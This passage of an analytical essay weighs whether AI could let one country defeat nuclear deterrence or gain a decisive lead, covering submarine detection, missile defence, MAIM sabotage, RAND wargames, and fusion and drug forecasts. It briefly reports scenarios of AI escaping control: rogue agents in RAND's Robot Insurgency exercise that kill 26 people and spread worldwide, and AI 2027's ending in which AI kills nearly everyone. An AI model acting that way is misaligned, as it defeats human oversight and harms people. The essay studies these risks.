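A simple model shows how close to perfect an attack would have to be. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads, and each has the same independent chance p of surviving the first strike and getting through the attacker's missile defences. The chance that none arrives is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. For that to be 90%, p can be at most

1 − 0.9^(1/200) = 0.0005

or about 0.05%, which is one warhead in 1,900.

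| Destroyed before launch | Survivors intercepted | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 20 | Almost zero |
| 90% | 90% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99% | 95% | 0.1 | 90% |

Destroying 90% of a 200-warhead arsenal and intercepting 90% of the rest would be a major military success, but two warheads would still arrive on average. Larger arsenals are even harder to defeat. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in early 2025, which would lower the limit on each warhead's chance of arriving to under 0.02%.

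Real warheads' chances of survival aren't independent, because many share a submarine or a launch site. If the 200 warheads were spread over four submarines at sea, the attacker would need about a 97% chance of sinking each submarine. That is easier to achieve than 99.95% for each warhead, but missing one submarine would leave dozens of warheads intact. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

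He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, distinguish three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy the weapons, which means finding every submarine and mobile launcher. It could also stop the missiles in flight or cut the communications that carry the order to fire.

### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and almost all other radio waves. Navies therefore listen for them, but only low-frequency sound travels far, and ships, waves and animals make the sea noisy. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in February 2009.

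AI could look for submarines by combining faint signals that reveal little separately, such as a sound, a wake on the surface and the slight distortion a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Pruet and colleagues think better superconductors could make magnetic sensors practical to deploy across large areas. But a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor needs to be 1,000 times as sensitive to work at ten times the range.

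Today's airborne magnetic detectors can detect a submarine from about a kilometre away. If submarines patrol 50 million square kilometres of ocean, covering all of it at once would take at least 16 million detectors. If each had a range of ten kilometres, it would take at least 160,000. A rich country with automated factories might be able to build that many. However, waves, currents and solar storms also disturb the magnetic field, and more sensitive detectors pick up more of these disturbances.

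In OpenAI's scenario of tenfold faster research, undersea sensing in 2040 would already be 50 years ahead of what planners would have expected for about 2080. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would retire around 2080, but would not yet have made its first patrol by 2040.

The weakness in the scenario is real, since a navy cannot replace its submarines every few years. But the attacker would still have to build and place the sensors, and faster research would not make a submarine's magnetic field stronger. The same research might also produce better ways to hide an old submarine.

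Pimpale (2026), a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, is more confident in satellites. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that radar satellites could spot the wakes of moving submarines, and that lasers could detect submarines up to 200 metres down. Underwater drones would then follow each detected submarine.

The laser figure looks optimistic. Clear ocean water removes roughly 3% of blue-green light per metre, so about one part in 440 of the light would remain after the round trip to a submarine 100 metres down, and only one part in 200,000 at 200 metres. Cloud would block the laser completely. A submarine can also dive deeper, hide under ice, or slow down to leave a weaker wake.

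Other countermeasures are cheap. A navy can jam or destroy the sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China mostly keep their missile submarines near home, where their own ships can chase off foreign drones. One strategist has suggested moving missile submarines into Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, where no foreign navy could hunt them.

At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. That did not let the United States disarm the Soviet Union, which also had hundreds of missiles on land. Winter-Levy cites an estimate by the researcher Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least another 20 years, but if AI made research ten times faster, 20 years of research would take two.

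### Tracking mobile launchers

China and Russia also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide under netting, beneath bridges and in tunnels. The trucks are easy to destroy if the attacker knows exactly where they will be when its missile lands. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and by then a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would shrink the circle to about 140 square kilometres.

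Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and darkness, and AI is good at searching those images. But a satellite in low orbit can view any one place for only minutes at a time, so following a truck continuously would take many satellites. According to Pimpale, the United States will launch the first satellite of such a network in 2028.

Trucks carrying nuclear missiles are probably easier to find than submarines, because radar works on land. China relies partly on these trucks, and its missile submarines are noisier than American ones, so it is more vulnerable to an American lead in AI than the United States is to a Chinese one.

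Still, radar cannot detect what is inside a tunnel, and a cheap metal decoy can look much like a truck. If a country hides 100 launchers among 900 decoys, an attacker who cannot tell them apart has to destroy all 1,000. In the 1991 Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses to show what a technological lead can do, coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and the US Air Force's own survey later found no firm proof that they had destroyed any. Sensors have improved greatly since then.

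### Missile defence

If a first strike destroyed most of the rival's weapons, missile defences would have to stop only the rest. Pimpale suggests putting tens of thousands of interceptors in low orbit. They could hit missiles soon after launch, but each would circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so most would be too far away at any given moment. The American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that stopping ten North Korean missiles launched together would take about 16,000 interceptors. At that ratio, 50,000 interceptors could stop about 30 missiles launched together.

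The rival can respond by putting more missiles at one launch site. Ten extra missiles there would force the attacker to add 16,000 interceptors, because it cannot keep all its interceptors above that site. Intercepting the warheads later, in space, is difficult because there is no air to slow a light decoy balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead.

A rival could also avoid the missile defences, as James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Countries fail to keep out huge quantities of smuggled drugs, he notes, so they might also fail to keep out small nuclear bombs. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears that American missile defences will improve.

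### Disabling command systems

A cyberattack might stop a government from ordering its nuclear forces to fire. This would require much less hardware than hunting submarines, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary. The rival could fire once technicians restored contact, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before then.

The countermeasures are again cheap. Armed forces can isolate their command networks from other computers, keep codes on paper and give crews orders in advance. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. These measures make it harder to block retaliation, but they can make an accidental or mistaken launch more likely.

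Pimpale also thinks AI is unlikely to hack early-warning systems outright, though it might confuse or delay them. An attacker has little chance to rehearse, because a test on the real network might reveal the method.

Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He considers such an AI fanciful, and notes that nobody can plan against an opponent with unlimited powers. His conclusion that deterrence will survive therefore assumes that AI won't have these abilities.

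### Could AI make a disarming strike practical?

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome several of these obstacles together. He imagines better sensors finding submarines and launchers, and millions or even billions of mouse-sized drones slipping behind enemy lines to sabotage nuclear forces. He does not show how drones that small would cross thousands of kilometres, stay powered and damage a missile in a sealed silo.

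Pimpale argues in more detail that disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, one side can easily build more missiles than the other can afford to stop. Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. In his example, the leader's interceptors then cost $100,000 each, while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million.

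That example requires the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold, because a tenfold fall would only make it as expensive as the missile. Pimpale's evidence may not support even a tenfold fall. In the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, he found that research and development made up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales 21% or 22%. If AI eliminated all of these expenses, production would still cost 31% to 51% of the original total, so the cost of rockets would fall only roughly two- to threefold.

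Production could get cheaper too, because the price of parts bought from suppliers includes the suppliers' engineering work. Pimpale's example is the star tracker, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. One can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. For the total cost to fall tenfold, production costs would have to drop by roughly 70% to 80%, even if research and administration were free.

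Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argued in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that part of the problem of tracking hidden weapons may be beyond any computer. Software has to combine reports from many sensors and decide which ones describe the same object. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match 20 reports to 20 objects, and decoys add more. Air traffic systems sort out similar data every day without checking every match, but aircraft usually identify themselves and controllers can tolerate an occasional error. An attacker trying to disarm a rival has to find almost every weapon while the rival tries to deceive it.

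Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse the whole attack. If 1,000 steps all have to work and each has a 99.9% chance of working, the attack succeeds 37% of the time. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president could test the system on American submarines during exercises, but not on Chinese crews that had changed their habits in a crisis.

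The case for deterrence is strongest if rivals have time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress in AI could change their conclusion. Pimpale warns that a trailing country may notice the danger too late, and that each new silo may cost that country more than it costs the leader to counter. Even so, the leader needs to be nearly certain that its plan will work, and every weapon or good decoy the trailing country adds reduces that certainty.

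### Power without a disarming strike

Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection a few nuclear weapons can give. Its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, but the United States cannot safely invade it or force it to give up its nuclear weapons. North Korea could also bombard Seoul with conventional weapons, so nuclear weapons are only part of the explanation. A country made rich by cheap fusion or new drugs could buy a larger army, but it still could not conquer a nuclear power without risking its own cities.

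Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction rather than a wrestling match. The winner is the side willing to accept more nuclear risk, which may be the weaker side if it cares more about the outcome. Winter-Levy gives the example of Russia, which has an economy about one-fifteenth the size of America's but can always threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war over issues it considers vital.

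Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival better than they protect its allies or distant interests. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue opponents with cyberweapons or drones while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overturn the nuclear balance.

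A lead in conventional weapons might decide who controls Taiwan, for example, if neither side considered the island worth a nuclear war. That would be a lasting gain in territory and influence, though far short of domination. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AI well on the battlefield might take such territory, but he suspects that better sensors and targeting will help defenders more, because attackers have to leave cover to advance.

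### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. He and his coauthors, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, think rivals would act before any country gained a strategic monopoly. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tries to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter every country from trying.

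They believe the leading AI powers are already in this situation, because data centres are easy to damage. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of their AI work to avoid false alarms.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, disputes nearly all of this. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Their intelligence on each other's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war, and there would be no obvious threshold for attacking. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also use it to block the attack.

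Covert sabotage avoids some of these objections. It needs no bombers, and a government might approve it on weaker evidence because the victim might never prove who was responsible. But sabotage small enough to hide might delay a project by only weeks. Stopping the project would take a larger attack, which would be much harder to hide and more likely to start a war.

Frelinger and Mueller propose a different approach, the "AGI Rideout" strategy. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. A rival has less reason to attack data centres if the attack would achieve little. Being able to withstand a rival's new weapons would also give the United States less reason to panic when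 that rival moves ahead.

Karl Mueller explains in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a country has to pay for backup sites and tighter security before any attack happens, and that both may slow its AI research. It also has to protect chip factories, power lines and researchers, because an attacker can choose the weakest point.

Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence, with inspections to verify compliance. They argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. The table uses invented values to show one side's results in a simple version.

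| This side's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

With these values, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would always be the better choice. Katzke and Futerman think racing alone is worth less than it seems, because it could provoke a war, the country could lose control of its own AI, and whoever controlled the AI could overturn the country's democracy. The model makes the disagreement clearer but can't settle it, because someone who thinks these dangers are small would fill in the table with different numbers.

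### How belief can start a crisis

A government decides whether to attack based on what it expects to happen, so a weapon that does not exist can still cause a war. Suppose a trailing government counts a rival's decisive lead as a loss of 100. It expects a preventive strike on the rival's data centres to bring a loss of 20, including from retaliation, and to have a 50% chance of preventing that lead. The strike then looks worthwhile if the government thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to gain the lead without it.

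That calculation does not include whether the rival could really build the weapon. An overconfident official's speech, a false intelligence report or a company's exaggerated claim could push the estimate above 40%. Katzke and Futerman point out that American advocates of the race give China and Russia reason to worry by openly saying that its aim is military superiority.

The fear can also cause damage without an attack. Pimpale expects worried governments to build more warheads, threaten each other's satellites and rely more on launching their missiles as soon as sensors report an attack. Launching on warning protects missiles from a first strike, but it leaves only minutes to discover a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect how much risk countries will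 take when they add AI to their nuclear forces.

Experts disagree about whether faster progress would make this worse. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the 2025 volume, argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period when nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a quick, open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in another chapter that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which governments may abandon once they think AI could decide a war.

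History gives some reason to expect restraint. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but let China test a bomb in 1964. It had also left the Soviet programme alone while it was the only country with atomic bombs. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A leader considering an attack on American or Chinese data centres would have to worry about nuclear retaliation.

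Mueller adds that China might not want to stop American AI research. It could let American companies pay for the discoveries, then copy them and try to apply them more effectively. In that case, China would gain more from spying on data centres than from destroying them.

### What players did in the exercises

RAND has run a series of exercises called "The Day After AGI" to see how the US government might respond to a crisis. Each lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who usually play the president's senior security advisers, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future and unfolds in two turns.

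The Two Moonshots exercise comes closest to the question of a decisive lead. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs. The players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked for government support.

Many players wanted to speed up American AI with investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving companies access to classified data. They disagreed about how far to go against China. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Players who worried more about AI safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

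The players also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. That judgment might matter a great deal in a real crisis, and the company making the claim would have a financial interest in the answer.

In the Robot Insurgency exercise, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in another *Infinite Potential* report, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first turn, nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

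| Players in the four runs | Number |
|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 15 |

The players' responses depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they thought AI agents had acted alone, they wanted China's help to shut down networks before the agents spread. A government could hardly prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so a mistaken accusation could turn an accident into a war. Players agreed on some steps that would help in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres.

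A third *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of ten exercises with 119 participants. The scenario began with a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Outside RAND, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which players explore possible futures of AI. The people who ran the games over four years concluded that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

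Many games were played, but their rules and scenarios came from people who already thought about AI risk, so repeating them cannot correct a shared assumption. RAND's scenarios have the same limitation. Players who are told that China will reach AGI within a year may argue about how to respond, but they have little time in two hours to question the premise.

The two RAND exercises about AGI and cyberattacks also put every player on the American side. They may show which arguments persuade American officials and analysts, but not how Chinese leaders would react. Half of the Robot Insurgency players had no senior role in government or research, and one of the four runs had no senior official. None of the players faced real consequences, so they may have been bolder or more cautious than in a real crisis.

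RAND uses these exercises to find out what information and plans a government would need, and they are well suited to that. They cannot give the probability of a war or show that a weapon would work. If a game's designers assume that AI can find every submarine, the game can only show how the players would respond. Testing whether AI can do this requires trials at sea, and navies keep most of the results secret.

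## Forecasts and expert surveys

Forecasters have to estimate dates that wargame designers set, such as when AGI arrives, and their estimates can eventually be checked against events. Fusion has the longest series of forecasts, because a trade body has asked companies much the same question every year since 2021. Forecasts about medicines and weapons are vaguer, and many depend on a forecast about AI.

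### What fusion companies expect

The Fusion Industry Association, which represents private fusion companies, surveyed 56 of them and published the results in July 2026. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026) reports that 71% expected the first fusion plant to deliver commercial electricity "by the 2030s", which presumably means before the end of that decade.

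| Survey | Companies | First plant by the end of the 2030s | First plant by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23 | 71% or 83% | |
| 2022 | 33 | Over 93% | |
| 2023 | 43 | 88% | |
| 2024 | 45 | 89% | 70% |
| 2025 | 53 | 84% | 53% |
| 2026 | 56 | 71% | |

In a 2021 survey of fusion companies, 71% considered fusion power achievable in the 2030s and 20% expected it in the 2040s or 2050s, according to The Engineer. The first figure is 83% in the Fusion Industry Association's own slides (2021), probably because they included companies that expected power before 2030. A dozen of the 35 known companies did not take part, according to Physics World's *Fusion industry predicts electricity generation by the 2030s* (2021).

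The table does not support the claim in Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) that confidence has grown since 2021. The 2026 figure is no higher than in 2021 and lower than in every year between. Still, the fall from 84% to 71% may represent only about six companies. Six companies also joined the survey in 2026 and three left, and the wording of the question may have changed.

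The share expecting a plant by 2035 fell from 70% to 53% between 2024 and 2025, the clearest sign that dates are slipping. In 2024 the association had said that timelines had not slipped and that the industry was hitting its milestones, according to Nuclear Engineering International. *The Global Fusion Industry* (Holland, 2024), by the association's chief executive, Andrew Holland, put scientific proof of concept in the mid-2020s. But by late 2026, no company had publicly shown a machine that released more fusion energy than it took to heat the fuel.

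The Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025) lets readers compare what companies say about themselves with what they say about the industry.

| Date | Own company on the grid | First plant anywhere on the grid | First commercially viable plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 31 of 41 (76%) | 24 of 45 (53%) | 15 of 44 (34%) |
| By 2040 | 37 of 41 (90%) | 38 of 45 (84%) | 29 of 44 (66%) |

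The first two columns are hard to reconcile, because 31 companies said they would have a plant on the grid by 2035, but only 24 expected the first plant anywhere by then. The association attributes such differences to different companies answering different questions. That is just possible, since eight companies skipped the question about the first plant. It seems more likely that some companies gave their official target when asked about themselves and a more candid estimate when asked about the industry.

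Fusion companies have a financial incentive to name early dates. In 2025 they estimated that they still needed $77 billion in total, eight times what the industry had raised (World Nuclear News, *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*, 2025). Venture capital funds usually have to return their investors' money in about ten years, so a founder who promised electricity in 2045 would struggle to raise money from one. People who think fusion is decades away are also unlikely to start a fusion company, and companies that fail drop out of later surveys.

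A first plant is also a long way from widespread deployment. In an earlier survey that Holland summarises, one company planned for a mature industry of 100 one-megawatt plants, and another for five million five-megawatt plants, which could produce about 50 times average American electricity demand. These answers are weak evidence of how large the industry will be, but they show that companies that agree on a date may have very different achievements in mind.

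### Fusion forecasts from outside the industry

Most forecasts from outside the fusion companies give later dates. A contributor to Land and Climate Review's *Nuclear fusion will change the world* calls the idea of fusion power within five years "ludicrous". The contributor expects the first plasmas that mostly heat themselves no earlier than the mid-2030s, and predicts that many of the companies promising faster progress will go bankrupt. The German academy acatech considers a power plant before 2045 unlikely.

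Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, was more hopeful. He told the BBC in September 2025 that AI and the work of American laboratories and companies would show how to harness fusion within five years, and that fusion would be on the grid in 8 to 15 years (2033 to 2040). His is one of the few fusion forecasts that explicitly include AI's contribution. But he is a politician promoting his government's programme, and he did not say how much later the date would be without AI.

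Even enthusiasts expect cheap fusion to take longer. When people at Fusion Fest, a conference in London in April 2026, were asked when fusion would cost as little as solar power, the most popular answer was within 20 years, or by 2046, according to Physics World. Solar power will probably be cheaper by then than it is now.

Expert estimates of the time to commercial fusion fell from more than 50 years in the early 2000s to about 20 years in the 2020s. The expected date therefore moved about ten years earlier, from the 2050s to the 2040s.

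### Forecasts about medicines

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies forecasting, regularly surveys a panel of more than 300 AI researchers, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. For results published in November 2025, it asked them which of three scenarios the world of 2030 would most resemble. In the fastest, AI shortens years of research to days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer. On average, the experts gave that scenario a 23% chance. They gave 28% to a slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant, and about half to a scenario between the two.

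Experts gave the 23% to the whole fast scenario, which combines a cancer cure by 2030 with AI that writes prize-winning novels and outperforms every software engineer, so it is not the probability of a cure alone. AI might produce one important drug even if progress otherwise matches the middle scenario. Any cure would still have to go through human trials.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, went further in an American television interview in April 2025, saying that AI might help to end all disease within a decade or so. Early in 2025 he hoped that Isomorphic's first drugs would enter clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later he expected them to do so by the end of 2026. Such a delay is ordinary for a drug company, but a forecast that has slipped by a year is a poor basis for trusting his much larger one about ending disease.

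Forecasts for a particular drug are easier to check. Rentosertib, for which AI chose both the target and the molecule, could win Chinese approval around 2030. But at the historical rates given earlier, a drug entering phase 3 has a 52% chance of approval. If rentosertib fails, the first approval of this kind might not come until the mid-2030s, after a competitor finishes its trials.

### Forecasts about weapons

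NATO's scientific organisation publishes long-range technology surveys that draw on its network of several thousand researchers. In the 2020 edition, *Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040*, it expected data, AI, autonomy, space technology and hypersonics to disrupt military capabilities within 5 to 10 years, if they weren't already doing so. It expected quantum technology, biotechnology and new materials to take 10 to 20 years to have that effect.

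The first forecast has done fairly well. Drones have changed the war in Ukraine, and China, Russia and the United States all have hypersonic missiles in service. But the forecast set no threshold for "disrupt", so almost any visible military use would count as a success. NATO also did not predict that any of these technologies would give one country a decisive lead. The 2025 edition is even harder to score. It is organised around six broad trends, including a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology.

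Forecasts of a weapon that could defeat nuclear deterrence come mostly from individuals. At one end of the range, Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence by the end of this decade and a decisive lead soon afterwards. At the other, Stefanick expects missile submarines to stay reliable for at least another 20 years. Nobody appears to have surveyed a large panel of experts on the question, and many of the people who know most about submarine detection could not answer freely.

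### *AI 2027* and forecasts that depend on AI

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario. In it, AI becomes better than any human programmer in March 2027, takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence around the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the developers slow down to make their AI safe, and by 2029 the world has fusion power and cures for many diseases. In the other, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

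The scenario therefore allows about two years between superintelligence and working fusion power. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to spend six years building its first power plant after finishing the physics. The scenario's shorter timeline depends on an industrial explosion as well as on superintelligence. Drugs also take years to develop after discovery. Rentosertib needs about nine and a half years from the choice of the molecule to approval. If AI discovered a drug instantly at the start of 2028 and the later stages took as long, approval would come in mid-2037.

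AI 2027 presented 2027 as the single most likely year for the main advances, though its forecasters said from the start that their median dates were later. At the end of 2025 they published a new model that moved the central date for fully automated programming to around 2030 or after. In April 2026 they moved it part of the way back because AI systems had improved at long tasks faster than the model assumed. They have been open about these changes, but a forecast that moves by years within a few months cannot support precise dates for the inventions that are supposed to follow.

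AI researchers expect a delay between human-level AI and faster technological progress. In a 2022 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, about 700 of them estimated the chance that progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimates were 20% within two years of that point and 80% within 30 years. Researchers now expect such machines much sooner than they did in 2022, but that does not by itself shorten the delay that follows.

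Most of the fusion dates come with no mention of AI. Holland lists AI among the reasons fusion is ready, and DIW Berlin includes its use in reactor development among the hopes that attract investors. AI improved greatly between 2021 and 2026, but fusion companies as a group did not bring their dates forward. The companies may have counted on AI from the start, or it may have helped too little to make up for delays elsewhere.

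### How well forecasters have done

Experts have often underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, in 2030. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, expected it in 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

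The same participants were too optimistic about two physical technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become cheaper than it did, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to spread faster than they did. Two examples don't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that people who were too cautious about AI are also too cautious about power plants.

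Someone who had predicted in 2021 exactly how good AI would be in 2026 would still not have foreseen the delays at the fusion companies Helion and Commonwealth.

### The dates side by side

The table compares forecasts that differ in what they count as success.

| Candidate | View | Date | What has to happen | Assumes AI speeds up research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Earliest | 2028 | Helion supplies power to Microsoft | Not stated |
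| Fusion | Central | 2030s | First plant delivers commercial electricity, according to most companies | Not stated |
| Fusion | Sceptical | 2045 or later | First power plant, according to acatech | Not stated |
| Medicines | Earliest | 2029 | Cures for many diseases, in *AI 2027* | Yes, enormously |
| Medicines | Central | About 2030 | China approves rentosertib | No further speed-up |
| Medicines | Sceptical | Mid-2030s | A similar drug wins approval after rentosertib fails | No further speed-up |
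| Weapons | Earliest | Early 2030s | Superintelligence gives a decisive military lead, according to Aschenbrenner | Yes, enormously |
| Weapons | Central | None | | |
| Weapons | Sceptical | After 2046 | Missile submarines stop being reliable, according to Stefanick | No |

The central date for fusion comes from companies with a financial interest in the technology, so a neutral panel might well choose a later one. The central date for medicines refers to a single drug, which falls far short of the wave of new treatments that could affect national power. Of the forecasts in the table, only those that assume a huge acceleration put a breakthrough on that scale before the mid-2030s.

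### The missing forecast of national power

None of these forecasts estimates how much stronger a breakthrough would make one country than another. The US National Intelligence Council did forecast national power in *Global Trends 2030*, published in 2012. It expected Asia to surpass North America and Europe combined by 2030, on a measure that included output, population, military spending and investment in technology, and thought China would probably overtake the United States as the largest economy a few years before 2030. In 2025 China's economy was still less than two thirds the size of the US economy at market exchange rates. The council misjudged even the ordinary growth of a large economy, and it had no way to include a breakthrough in AI-driven research.

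In the safer ending of the *AI 2027* scenario, the United States stays ahead and China's own AI helps bring down the Chinese government. *AI 2027* gives no probability for this outcome, which depends on dozens of earlier events in the scenario.

In *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026), Fusion for Energy, which manages the European Union's share of ITER, compares fusion funding in the United States, China, the European Union, Britain and Japan. American companies raised €2.41 billion between 2022 and 2025, or 54% of the private capital the report identified. China came second in total funding with €6.94 billion, of which €5.45 billion was public money. About €3.73 billion of that went to commercial companies under state control. Funding in the two countries is therefore close enough that money alone is no reason to expect either to hold a long monopoly.

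Holland predicts that fusion will weaken energy as a political weapon, because countries will manufacture energy instead of mining it, and "no dictator" will control its price. This is a trade body's hope, and it assumes that many countries will be able to build the plants or buy them freely. It is nearly the opposite of Fitch's expectation that the first country to put fusion on the grid could own the world economy. To test the two views, forecasters would need to estimate how long the first country's lead will last, such as the number of years between its tenth commercial fusion plant and a rival's.
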